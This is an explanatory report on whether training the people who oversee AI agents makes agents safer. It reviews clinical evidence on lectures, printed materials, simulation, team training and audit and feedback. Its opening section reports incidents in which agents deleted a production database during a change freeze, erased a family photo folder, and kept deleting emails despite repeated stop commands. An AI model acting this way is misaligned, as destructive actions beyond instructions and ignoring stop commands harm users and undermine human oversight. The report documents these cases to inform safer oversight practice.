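# Does training the people who operate AI agents improve safety?

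## What would it mean for training to make AI agents safer?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human input. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the person to act on its answers, an agent can edit files, send messages or spend money itself. An operator is a person who sets an agent's task, approves or watches its actions, or reviews its work, and who can stop it. Agents make mistakes, some of them irreversible, and companies and regulators often respond by requiring training for operators. Whether that training makes agents safer depends on what operators can do about a mistake and how much of the training they apply in their daily work.

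*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents in which interactions broke down between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Public reports cannot show how often such incidents happen, but they do show the kinds of problems operators face.

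### What an operator does

An office agent might have access to a company's shared drive and email account. Its operator might ask it to delete the files of finished projects and email each client to say that their project has closed.

Before the agent starts, the operator sets its task and permissions, such as which folders it may open, whether it can delete files permanently or only move them to a recycle bin, and whether it sends messages or saves them as drafts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about this kind of work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, and some drafted a plan with the agent or split a large task into pieces small enough to test. Instructions are weaker than permissions because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt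 against other requests. For example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes.

Operators also approve single actions. For example, an agent may show that it is about to delete 214 files and wait for a yes. Nobody can approve every step of a long run, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends approval at chosen points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, alongside monitoring and review in batches. Operators can also miss errors because the screen leaves out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a person who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of a command. For instance, "Delete files of closed projects" may look fine even when the underlying command names the wrong folder.

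Watching a run means following the agent's log as it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did this, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Even someone watching closely may not be able to stop an agent in time. One coding agent in the incident collection deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent empty her inbox and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they didn't work. She had to get to her computer to kill the process, and by then the agent had removed more than 200 emails.

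The developers talked most about the remaining job, reviewing finished work. It is the most familiar of the four because it resembles checking a colleague's work, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors and that people also need to supervise during the run. The problem is clearer with the office agent, because a reviewer who finds a message to the wrong client in the sent folder is too late to stop it.

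### From attending a course to avoiding harm

A course makes this agent safer only if the operator attends, learns something, can apply it in a test, uses it at work, catches errors by using it, and catches them early enough to avoid harm.

People who evaluate training have a standard vocabulary for most of this. Donald Kirkpatrick proposed it in the 1950s, and *The Kirkpatrick Model*, published by the firm that carries on his work, Kirkpatrick Partners, sets out the current version. Level 1, reaction, is how far learners find the training favourable, engaging and relevant. Level 2, learning, is how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. Level 3, behaviour, is whether they perform the critical behaviours at work. Level 4, results, is whether the organisation gets the outcome it wanted. Attendance falls below Level 1, and reaction is not a necessary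 step towards the later levels, since an operator can dislike a course and still learn from it.

| Link | Kirkpatrick level | How it can fail although the link before it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | None | The company requires the course, and some operators never open it. |
| Knowledge | 2 | The operator plays the video in a background window and cannot say which of the agent's actions are irreversible. |
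| Skill in a test | 2 | The operator can list the irreversible actions, but in a practice run approves a deletion in the wrong folder. |
| Behaviour at work | 3 | The operator spots the wrong folder in practice, then on a busy afternoon approves deletions without opening the file list. |
| Errors caught | 4 | The operator opens the file list every time, but the fault is in a message to a client, which the list does not show. |
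| Harm avoided | 4 | The operator sees the wrong deletion and presses stop after the files have gone. |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgement. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness*, a review of training for ambulance crews and other first responders, puts performance in a realistic simulation at a separate level, "2+", between recall of facts and behaviour at work. Errors caught could also count as behaviour, but they are grouped with results here because an operator can do everything the course taught and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) saw this in people who ran generic checks on an agent's code, felt confident and overlooked its silent defects.

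*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies of training, mostly outside medicine, and found only weak links between learners' reactions, learning and job performance. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect one. Learners' reactions correlated with their immediate learning at 0.08. Knowledge straight after the course correlated with job performance at 0.11, so test scores accounted for about 1% of the differences in how people later worked. Demonstrations of skill correlated with job performance somewhat more strongly, at 0.18. The paper distinguishes what a person "can do" at the end of a course from what the person "does do" at work, and the first only weakly predicted the second.

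These weak correlations are not evidence that training fails, because a whole group can improve even if the people who score highest on one measure don't score highest on the next. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled studies of training in *Effectiveness of training in organizations* and found average gains of about 0.6 standard deviations at each of Kirkpatrick's four levels. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would put the average trained person ahead of nearly three-quarters of untrained people. The correlations may be weak partly because the measures were poorly matched, since Alliger and colleagues found higher figures (0.16 against 0.04) where both measures stuck closely to the content of the course. Still, a high pass rate on a compliance programme's quiz is poor evidence about which operators will check the file list in March.

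Organisations nevertheless tend to measure the early links, which are easier to measure. In American survey data from the mid-1990s, cited by Alliger and colleagues, companies collected reactions for over 90% of courses, tested learning in about a third and checked behaviour on the job in about a tenth. Gallant, Oddone Paolucci and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 recent evaluations in *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education*, and reaction and learning were again the outcomes measured most often. They also criticise the model for assuming that each level leads to the next and for overlooking the learner's workplace. Kirkpatrick Partners addressed part of that criticism in 2026 by adding a "performance environment" to the model. For the person operating the office agent, that environment might be forty runs to review before lunch, a workload that training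 would not change.

### Kinds of training and kinds of error

The evidence on training differs by format. Didactic training is teaching by lecture, video or text, with little or no practice by the learner. In interactive training, learners practise, discuss or solve cases and get feedback on what they do. *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence* lists small-group work, role-play and case discussion as interactive forms, and notes that many courses mix didactic and interactive teaching. According to *Knowledge translation of research findings*, didactic meetings largely address gaps in knowledge, while interactive workshops can also address attitudes and skills.

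In audit and feedback, someone measures a professional's actual practice over a period and reports the results back to them, usually compared with a standard or with peers. *Audit and feedback*, from the medical review organisation Cochrane, treats this as a strategy in its own right, though hospitals often combine it with teaching. An operator of the office agent might learn that she opened the file list before 30% of last month's deletions, while her most careful colleagues did so before 90% of theirs.

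Training has to overcome, partly, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. This bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following automated advice, or approving an automated action, that is wrong. For example, the office agent marks a folder as safe to delete and the operator approves, although the folder holds a contract still in force. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the agent reports that all messages went out normally and the operator therefore never notices that one reached the wrong client.

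Two rates describe how well an operator handles such faults. The catch rate is the share of an agent's harmful or wrong actions that the operator detects and stops. The false-stop rate is the share of its acceptable actions that the operator wrongly blocks. Suppose the office agent proposes 200 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator blocks 6 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 190 good ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false-stop rate is 10%, yet only 6 of the 25 stops were justified, because few of the proposed actions were wrong. An operator who blocked everything would have a 100% catch rate, but the agent would get nothing done. Training that merely makes operators more suspicious can therefore look successful if only the catch rate is measured.

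### How a trial measures the effect

Operators who volunteer for a course are probably more careful than those who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate the course's effect. A randomised trial avoids this by letting chance decide who gets the training. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics or teams, instead of individuals. This suits training well because trained operators would otherwise pass on what they learn to untrained teammates. The drawback is that people in one team resemble each other, so ten teams of twenty generally provide less information than 200 people drawn separately.

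Trials of training often report a percentage-point change, which is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 46% is 6 points, or a relative increase of 15%. Good trials also subtract any change that happened without training. If trained operators go from checking 40% of deletions to checking 50%, while untrained operators go from 40% to 44%, the estimated effect of training is 6 points.

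### Why clinicians, and where the comparison may break

Research on training people to work with AI started late. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, found a great deal of knowledge about training human teams but no resources explicitly devoted to training teams of humans and AI. Medicine, by contrast, has decades of trials of continuing education. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, Bjørndal and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 81 randomised trials with more than 11,000 health professionals, and its 2021 Cochrane update covers 215 trials with more than 28,000.

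Like operators, clinicians are skilled, busy and already qualified, so a course has to change established habits in people who have other things to do. The 2009 review excluded trials that involved only undergraduates or measured only knowledge or test performance. It counted objective measures of practice or patients' health, so its evidence is about whether training affects practice and outcomes, where evidence about operators is scarcest. In many countries, professional bodies or regulators require clinicians to continue their education, much as some now require training for people who oversee AI.

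The comparison with clinical training may fail because the two kinds of training have different aims. A clinician usually learns to perform a practice that experts already know to be good. Nearly half the trials in Cochrane's review of audit and feedback dealt with prescribing, and about a third with ordering tests. In such cases, a researcher can define the right action in advance and count how often the doctor takes it. An operator who approves, watches or reviews an agent's work has to notice faults when most of the work is fine and the next fault may be unlike any before it. A course cannot list every fault, because agents choose their own steps. Operators are also checking work they did not do themselves. "It's not your code you're reviewing, it's somebody else's," one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, and compared it to reading another person's handwriting.

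Older research on supervising machines only partly fills the gap because, as Wang and colleagues observe, it covered trained operators of automation with fixed functions. The National Academies also left open whether methods that work for human teams also work with AI. They called for training with both accurate and inaccurate AI, and said simulation could expose trainees to events that are rare in real work. They also warned that courses will need constant reassessment because the AI changes.

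The clinical trials are fairly direct evidence about some of an operator's habits, such as denying the office agent permission to delete anything permanently, or keeping its messages as drafts until someone has read them. Much like prescribing the recommended drug, these are known good practices that a course can teach and an auditor can count. The trials are weaker evidence about whether a course would help the same operator notice one wrong folder among 214 files.

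## Do lectures and workshops change what clinicians do?

Lectures and workshops usually lead clinicians to follow recommended practice slightly more often, by about 4 to 6 percentage points. The gain varies widely from course to course, and patients' health improves less than clinicians' practice does. Most of the evidence comes from a Cochrane review of "educational meetings", a term that covers lectures, courses, seminars and workshops. The review first appeared in 2001, and researchers rewrote it in 2009 and 2021. Over those twenty years, the estimated effect shrank and the apparent advantage of workshops over lectures disappeared.

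### How one trial worked

An American trial by Dietrich and colleagues, published in 1992, tested two ways of getting doctors to detect cancer earlier. One was a one-day workshop for doctors, built around small-group discussion. The other was a facilitator who helped staff set up an office system for early detection. The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive the workshop, the facilitator, both, or neither. They measured ten cancer-screening behaviours 12 to 14 months later, long enough for any initial enthusiasm to fade.

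In the first edition of the Cochrane review, O'Brien, Freemantle and colleagues (2001) reported that the workshop improved one of the ten behaviours and had no effect on the other nine. The one improvement may be due to chance, because even if a workshop did nothing, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Dietrich and colleagues also assigned whole practices but analysed the results as if they had assigned individuals, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

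In this trial, reorganising the work through the office system achieved more than teaching staff in the workshop. When Forsetlund and colleagues reanalysed the trial for the 2009 edition, practices with only the workshop were 8 points behind practices with only the office system, after subtracting the gap that existed beforehand. Adding the office system to the workshop raised the number of patients tested for hidden blood in the stool by a relative 12%.

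Most trials in the review simply compare a course with no course. Follow-up in the 2009 edition ranged from 14 days to two years, with a median of six months, so the results are limited evidence on whether gains last.

### How the estimate shrank

In the 2001 edition, O'Brien and colleagues graded 36 comparisons from 32 studies by the size of the effect. Six of the ten comparisons of interactive workshops showed moderate or moderately large effects, as did 12 of the 19 comparisons of courses that mixed workshops with lectures. In the seven comparisons of lectures alone, the only statistically significant result was for one of four measures in a single trial. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that interactive workshops can produce moderately large changes in practice and that lectures alone probably do not change it.

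The grading scale partly explains why the results looked so good. An effect counted as "moderately large", the top grade, if the gap was more than 20 percentage points or more than 30% in relative terms. If 10% of untrained doctors' patients received a test and 14% of trained doctors' patients did, the relative gap would be 40%, so the course would get the top grade even though only four more patients in a hundred received the test. The conclusion about lectures was also uncertain, because some of the studies were small (the smallest in the review had 13 participants) and a small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

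In 2009, Forsetlund and colleagues added 49 trials and changed the method. They reported the gain in percentage points and left trials with a high risk of bias, or with no measurements from before the course, out of the main analysis. For yes-or-no measures of practice, such as whether a patient received the recommended drug, that analysis included 30 of the 81 trials. The median gain was 6 points. Half of the comparisons fell between 1.8 and 15.9 points, and the full range was from a loss of 2 to a gain of 36. The median gain in patients reaching their treatment goals was 3 points, but only five trials had suitable data.

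In the much larger 2021 edition, Forsetlund and colleagues found an average gain in practice of 6.8 points and a median of 4. The average is higher, probably because a few very successful courses pull it up. The 95% confidence interval for the average is narrow, from 6.6 to 7.0, but it is a poor guide to how the next course will do, because a quarter of the comparisons showed a gain of less than 0.3 points and another quarter showed more than 13.

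In this edition, the effect on patients falls further below the effect on practice. Patients' outcomes improved by 3.3 points on average, but the median was 0.1, so patients in a typical comparison gained almost nothing. For outcomes measured on a scale instead of as yes or no, the median relative improvement was 20% for practice and 2% for patients. Some of the effect is inevitably lost, since a doctor can prescribe the right drug to a patient who never takes it.

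Both editions rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate, the second-highest of four grades, but for different reasons. In 2009 the reviewers marked it down because the results varied in ways they could not fully explain. In 2021 they expected the results to vary, so they did not mark it down for that. They marked it down because most of the studies had an unclear risk of bias, according to *Etterutdanning kan bedre helsearbeidernes praksis og pasientenes helse* (Reinar, Forsetlund and Rose, 2021), a Norwegian summary by three of the reviewers.

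Most of the likely errors would make training look more effective than it is. In the 2009 review, small trials with large gains were not balanced by small trials with losses, and the reviewers warned that trials with fewer than 100 professionals may exaggerate the benefit. In the 2021 review, studies tended to report larger effects if they had a high risk of bias or the same statistical error as Dietrich's. It is therefore more sensible to expect the median gain of 4 points from an ordinary course than the average of 6.8.

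The reviewers do not plan to update their comparison of meetings with no meetings, because they think more trials are unlikely to change the result. But their search ended in November 2016, so the review does not cover the past ten years of online training.

### Are workshops better than lectures?

In the 2009 edition, lectures improved practice more than purely interactive courses did, reversing the 2001 edition's finding. The median gain was 13.6 points for courses that mixed lectures with interaction, 6.9 for lectures and 3.0 for purely interactive courses.

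Forsetlund and colleagues suspected that the way they had classified the courses partly explained this result. Many trial reports barely described the teaching, and the reviewers classed a course as mixed whenever they were in doubt. They suggested merging the mixed and interactive groups in future, and on that basis they still thought that courses with some interaction appeared more effective than lectures alone. But this compares different trials, which also differed in their topics, their audiences and the behaviour the courses were meant to change.

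A fairer test randomly assigns similar clinicians to a lecture or a workshop, but very few researchers have run one. SUPPORT Summaries (2016) describes the only such trial with usable data as of 2009, which aimed to improve prescribing for acute diarrhoea in Indonesia. Interactive meetings scored 1.4 points better than lectures, a difference small enough to be chance. By 2021 there were three trials with yes-or-no measures of practice, covering 370 professionals in total, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and drew no conclusion. When they compared results across all the trials, lectures were, if anything, associated with larger gains.

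*Effective in-service training design and delivery* reports that Mansouri and Lockyer's 2007 meta-analysis of 31 studies found that teaching had larger effects when it was interactive, used several methods and addressed a small group from one discipline. The meta-analysis included tests of knowledge as well as practice, so some of the advantage may be in what people learned rather than in what they did.

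Nobody has shown that lectures and workshops are equally good either. Researchers have not run most of the trials that could settle the question, and the 2021 reviewers called for them. Until someone runs them, a company that replaces a training video with a workshop cannot cite this literature as proof that the workshop will change behaviour more.

### Why some courses work much better than others

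Forsetlund and colleagues looked for explanations by checking whether trials with certain features, such as high attendance, reported larger gains. An employer could check four of these features before paying for a course.

| Feature | 2009 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance before the course | No relation to the size of the gain | Possibly larger gains |
| High attendance | Larger gains | Possibly larger gains |
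| Complexity of the behaviour | Median change of −0.3 points for high complexity, 10.5 for moderate and 4.7 for low | Possibly larger gains for less complex behaviours |
| Seriousness of the outcome | Median gain of 7.1 points for high seriousness, 9.8 for moderate and 2.9 for low | Possibly larger gains for more important outcomes |

There is good evidence that training improves practice more when more of the staff attend, and the explanation is obvious. If a course improves the practice of those who attend by 10 points and 60% of staff attend, the average improvement across all staff is 6 points. Only 44 of the 81 trials in the 2009 review reported attendance of 80% or more. The reviewers note that professionals may choose courses on subjects that interest them and that they already handle well. The staff who don't attend may therefore have the most to gain, so raising attendance might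 help more than this arithmetic suggests.

The complexity of the behaviour is more relevant to AI agents. The reviewers rated a behaviour as highly complex if it involved many separate actions, called for difficult judgements or skills, or depended on changes in the organisation. The median effect of courses aimed at such behaviours was zero. Approving and reviewing an agent's work would probably rate as complex on this scale. However, moderately complex behaviours improved more than simple ones, so the effect did not shrink steadily as complexity rose.

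Seriousness follows a similar but slightly less consistent pattern. The reviewers rated acute problems with grave consequences as highly serious, prevention as moderate, and the number of tests or prescriptions as low. Clinicians seem to change less when they see little at stake for the patient. Earlier performance may also matter, because a doctor who already follows a guideline 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. This explanation has the weakest support of the four, since the relation appeared in 2021 but not in 2009.

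All of these findings are tentative. In 2009 the reviewers abandoned an analysis of ten possible explanations together because 36 comparisons were too few. In 2021 they examined 22 features one at a time, with some odd results. Shorter meetings were associated with larger gains, and courses that included skills training with smaller ones. Practising a skill is unlikely to reduce the gains. Perhaps organisers save long, practical courses for behaviours that are hard to change, which would make those courses look less effective than they are.

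Looking at a narrower subject has not made the variation in results easier to explain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis to identify behavioural content and active ingredients* covers training to reduce antibiotic use in hospitals. Across 26 studies, it found no evidence that results depended on whether the training was about starting an antibiotic or scaling one back, or on whether it took place in one ward or several.

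The trials also provide little evidence about intensive courses. Forsetlund and colleagues defined an intensive course as interactive teaching in a small group, led by someone from the participants' own organisation, with more than ten sessions or at least five days in total. None of the 36 comparisons in the 2009 review met that definition, and 27 of them tested courses in the least intensive category.

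However, more support does not always improve results. A trial by Browner and colleagues compared a three-hour seminar on cholesterol with the same seminar followed by further seminars, patient leaflets, office visits and reminders. Doctors in both groups screened 51% of their patients. Those who got the extra support managed 34% of patients according to the guidelines, compared with 33% for those who attended only the first seminar. In the 2001 edition, O'Brien and colleagues had found that the seminar alone did no better than no training.

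### Printed materials and personal visits

Sending clinicians something to read is far cheaper than running lectures or workshops. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020) covers 84 studies of journal articles, guidelines and similar material. In the randomised trials, printed material alone improved practice by a median of 4 points, with the middle half of results between 1 and 9. The certainty of the evidence is again moderate. Patients' outcomes improved by a median of 2 points, which the reviewers interpret as probably little or no difference. In one small trial, a computerised version did no better than paper.

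*Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* describes two trials in which printed material achieved little. In England, researchers gave some of 42 family doctors a guideline-based chart for treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes. Their patients received higher doses and saw the doctor more often, but their blood pressure was no better controlled than other patients'. In a larger Canadian trial, a one-page summary of an angina guideline did not change doctors' prescribing of beta-blockers, a standard type of heart drug. Reviewers disagree about whether printed material works at all. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, cites one by Grudniewicz and colleagues that found no benefit for primary care doctors' knowledge or behaviour, or for their patients.

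Even so, the 4 points for printed material equal the median for educational meetings in 2021. The two figures come from different trials, so they do not show that a leaflet is as good as a workshop. But courses nearly always come with handouts, and few researchers have tested a course without them, so some of the improvement credited to the teaching may come from the handouts.

In an educational outreach visit, a trained person visits clinicians at work and often tailors the advice to their practice or the obstacles they face. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) reports a median gain of 5.6 points across 34 comparisons. The results for prescribing were unusually consistent, with the middle half of comparisons between 3.0 and 6.5 points. For other behaviours the middle half ranged from 3.6 to 16 points, and the reviewers could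 not explain the spread. An employer who wants a small but fairly predictable change in one specific decision therefore has a better case for personal visits than for a course.

Few studies have compared meetings directly with other methods, and their results conflict. In the two trials available in 2009, meetings did 8 points worse than Dietrich's office system and 1.4 points worse than outreach visits. In the six studies available by 2021, meetings did about 10 points better than alternatives such as text messages, fees and office systems. The reviewers rated the certainty of that result as low.

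### Practising on simulators

Simulation lets clinicians make mistakes on a mannequin, a model or a computer before they treat a patient, rather than only discussing cases in a seminar. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies with about 35,000 trainees, many of whom were learning procedures such as keyhole surgery. Compared with no training, simulation improved knowledge by 1.2 standard deviations and how well trainees performed a skill in a test by about 1.1. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.1 puts the average trained person ahead of about 86% of untrained people.

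The effects were smaller on measures closer to the patient. Trainees' behavior with real patients improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, and patient outcomes improved by 0.5. Only 32 of the studies measured patient outcomes.

Half a standard deviation is still a substantial benefit and looks much better than the results for ordinary courses, but the simulator studies were less strict. Only 137 of the 609 were randomised. About two-thirds had no comparison group and tested the same people before and after training, so any improvement from ordinary experience counted as an effect of the simulator. Also, many participants were students or beginners, who have more to learn than experienced clinicians on a refresher course.

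The type of skill probably matters too. A surgeon practising a stitch repeats a known movement and can see at once whether it held. Simulation is therefore a promising way to rehearse stopping an agent that has started deleting files, but the results are less informative about spotting unfamiliar faults.

### Did team training save lives in surgery?

The most impressive result for training in medicine comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American veterans. In 2006 it began introducing a programme for operating-room staff that borrowed from airline crew training. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use checklists to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing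 after it. Four coaching calls followed over the next year.

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received a team training programme with 34 that had not, in a sample of 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Few studies of training for any profession have reported an effect on deaths at this scale.

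The absolute changes are less dramatic. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the untrained ones. Both groups ended at the same rate, and the trained hospitals improved more because they started with a higher one. A hospital that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year whatever it does, so some of the extra improvement may have happened without training.

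Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this problem. They estimated how likely each hospital was to have received the training, based on its size, its location, the complexity of its work and its earlier rates of death and complications, and then compared trained and untrained hospitals with similar likelihoods. In this comparison, the death rate fell about 50% more in the trained hospitals than in the untrained ones. The figure compares the sizes of the two falls and does not mean that deaths halved, although a later review, *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, reports it as a reduction of almost 50%.

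The correction can account only for what the researchers measured, which did not include how ready each hospital was to change. The VHA asked its regional directors to rank possible training dates by their hospitals' readiness, and it tried to give them their first or second choice. Keen, well-organised hospitals may therefore have gone first, and they might have improved without the training. The headline comparison also covers 2006 to 2007 for the untrained hospitals but 2007 to 2008 for 32 of the 74 trained hospitals, though the researchers' fuller analysis did adjust for trends over time.

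Even if the programme did save lives, the reason may have been its briefings rather than its teaching. The VHA required trained hospitals to hold briefings and debriefings, which gave teams a set time to discover that a patient was taking blood thinners or that the right implant was missing. Neily and colleagues suspect that the briefings were a key reason for the fall in deaths. Hospitals that reported more briefings also had lower mortality, though nobody audited those reports. The link with time in the programme is no help in choosing between these explanations, because each extra quarter of coaching was also an extra quarter of briefings.

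Checklists may explain some of the improvement. Neily and colleagues cite an earlier study of eight hospitals that reported fewer deaths after they introduced a surgical checklist without the VHA's training. But results with checklists are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies, including one from the United States in which the checklist came with team training, monitoring and coaching. In that study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but mortality barely changed, from 0.9% to 1.0%.

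Later work on team training has not settled the matter. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications also fell in the VHA programme, but it used data from the same rollout, so the same doubts apply. *Dedicated teams* also covers a smaller study by Forse and colleagues, in which mortality fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of team training but was back up to 1.5% a year later. British researchers tested similar training, alone and combined with changes to how work was organised, but could not show that patients benefited. *Safer delivery of surgical services* explains that showing a benefit would take a much larger study, and recommends testing the combination.

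A trial by Duclos and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of training. After the surgical checklist was introduced, they randomly assigned operating-room teams from 31 hospitals to receive team training or not. Deaths fell in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. If the researchers had studied only the trained teams, they might have credited the training with a fall that was happening anyway. The result doesn't rule out a benefit, because the estimate was very imprecise. The change in the odds of death with training could have been anywhere from 62% better to 72% worse than without it. *Dedicated teams* also criticises the trial's methods, particularly its inadequate blinding.

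The VHA's results are therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence for a package of joint training, compulsory briefings and a year of coaching. An employer who copied only the training day would be relying on the part with the least evidence behind it.

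## Does feedback on their own record change clinicians more?

Giving clinicians feedback on their own record improves their practice about as much as sending them to educational meetings. In Cochrane's 2025 review of audit and feedback, recommended practice rose by a median of 2.7 percentage points and a mean of 6.2, compared with a median of 4 and a mean of 6.8 for educational meetings. These figures come from different trials, and many feedback programmes also included teaching, so the comparison can't establish which method is better.

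One might expect feedback to change clinicians much more than a course does, because it can correct their mistaken beliefs about their own performance. Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) point out in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* that health professionals are poor judges of their own work. A doctor who wrongly believes that she rarely prescribes unnecessary antibiotics can assume that a lecture on overprescribing is about her colleagues, but a graph of her own prescriptions is harder to dismiss.

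### How the cycle works

The organisers of a feedback programme choose a standard, such as not prescribing antibiotics for a common cold. They measure how often each doctor meets it, usually from existing records, and report the result to the doctor. They also set a target, for example the rate the best quarter of doctors achieve. Some months later they measure again, which shows whether practice has changed and starts the next round.

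Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, explain the method through control theory, a psychological account of how people regulate their own behaviour. A doctor who receives a report compares her results with the target. If she is satisfied, she carries on as before, and if not, she looks for a way to close the gap. The method therefore depends on organisers measuring good practice accurately and on professionals wanting to close the gaps they see. Ivers and Foy note that doctors often object instead that their patients are different or that the data are inadequate, or do not know how to improve.

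### Letters to Ontario's family doctors

*Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing* (Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version of this cycle in Ontario, Canada. In January 2022 the researchers posted a letter to about 4,000 randomly chosen family doctors and sent nothing to a control group of about 1,000. The letter showed how often the doctor had prescribed antibiotics to patients aged 65 or over, alongside the median for the province and the rate achieved by the lowest-prescribing quarter of doctors. It described that rate as an achievable target. It also included recommended treatment lengths and advice on talking to patients about antibiotics. The researchers posted the same letter again a month later.

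Over the next six months, doctors who got the letter wrote 56.0 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 visits, compared with 59.4 in the control group. After adjustment for earlier prescribing, this was a relative reduction of 5%. The absolute difference was only about a third of a percentage point, because doctors prescribed antibiotics at only about 6% of visits. Prescriptions for conditions that rarely or never need antibiotics fell by 11%, and courses longer than seven days fell by 15%. The results were similar after a year.

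The researchers excluded about 4,000 Ontario doctors who had already signed up for a voluntary feedback scheme. The result is therefore about doctors who had not asked for feedback, which makes it more relevant to a compulsory programme.

The trial also tested a response to the objection that "my patients are different". Half of the letters adjusted the comparison for patients' age, health, income and other factors, and said so on the first page. The adjustment did not reduce prescribing, which was about 1% higher with the adjusted letters than with the others. A graphic about the harms of antibiotics, added to half of the letters, made no clear difference either. Perhaps doctors who raise the objection would not have changed anyway, or few of them read the letter closely enough to notice the adjustment.

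A 5% reduction can be worthwhile if it is cheap to achieve. In *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) estimated that the feedback cost 5.50 Canadian dollars per doctor and that each dollar spent returned $8.82 to the health system, with an uncertainty range of $1.32 to $22.56.

Pooled results look better than Ontario's. In *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Xu, Brown and colleagues reviewed 56 randomised trials and found that feedback reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 11%, but they rate the certainty of that figure as low, partly because the pattern of results suggests that some disappointing trials are missing. In Scotland, *An Audit and Feedback Intervention for Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing* (Elouafkaoui, Young and colleagues, 2016) included all 795 eligible dental practices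 and found a reduction of 5.7%. The large Ontario and Scottish trials agree closely, so 5 or 6% is probably a more realistic expectation for a posted report than 11%.

### Why the mean is twice the median

The 2025 Cochrane review covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in about four-fifths of them. The main analysis uses 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback on 558 yes-or-no measures of practice. The median gain was 2.7 points, and the middle half of results ran from 0.0 to 8.6. The mean was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The review rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

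A few very successful programmes can produce a gap like this between the mean and the median. Suppose nine hospitals try feedback and their gains are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 29 points. The median, or middle result, is 3. The mean is 6 because the last hospital's gain is more than half of the total. The two Cochrane figures also differ in method, because the mean gives large trials more weight and accounts for trials that reported several measures.

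Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 25 hospitals in rural China in which a programme reduced antibiotic prescribing for children with coughs, colds and similar infections by an estimated 29 percentage points, after adjustment. At monthly meetings, the doctors who prescribed the most had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. The share of these children prescribed antibiotics fell from 82% to 40% within six months, while in the comparison hospitals it fell from 75% to 70%. But the programme also trained the doctors and taught parents about antibiotics, and there was far more overprescribing to eliminate than in most places.

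The median is the better guide for a manager planning a single programme. About half of the measures improved by less than 2.7 points, and about a quarter did not improve at all. The mean is more useful to a health service that runs dozens of programmes, because a few large successes would raise its total. Such a service has good reason to check results early, so it can expand the programmes that work and drop the others. As with courses, the confidence interval does not help predict one programme's result.

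The reviewers also report an odds ratio of 1.47, with an interval from 1.31 to 1.64. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the odds of recommended practice were about one and a half times as high with feedback as without it. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting level. An odds ratio of 1.47 would raise the share of the time doctors follow a guideline from 50% to nearly 60%, but from 90% to only 93%.

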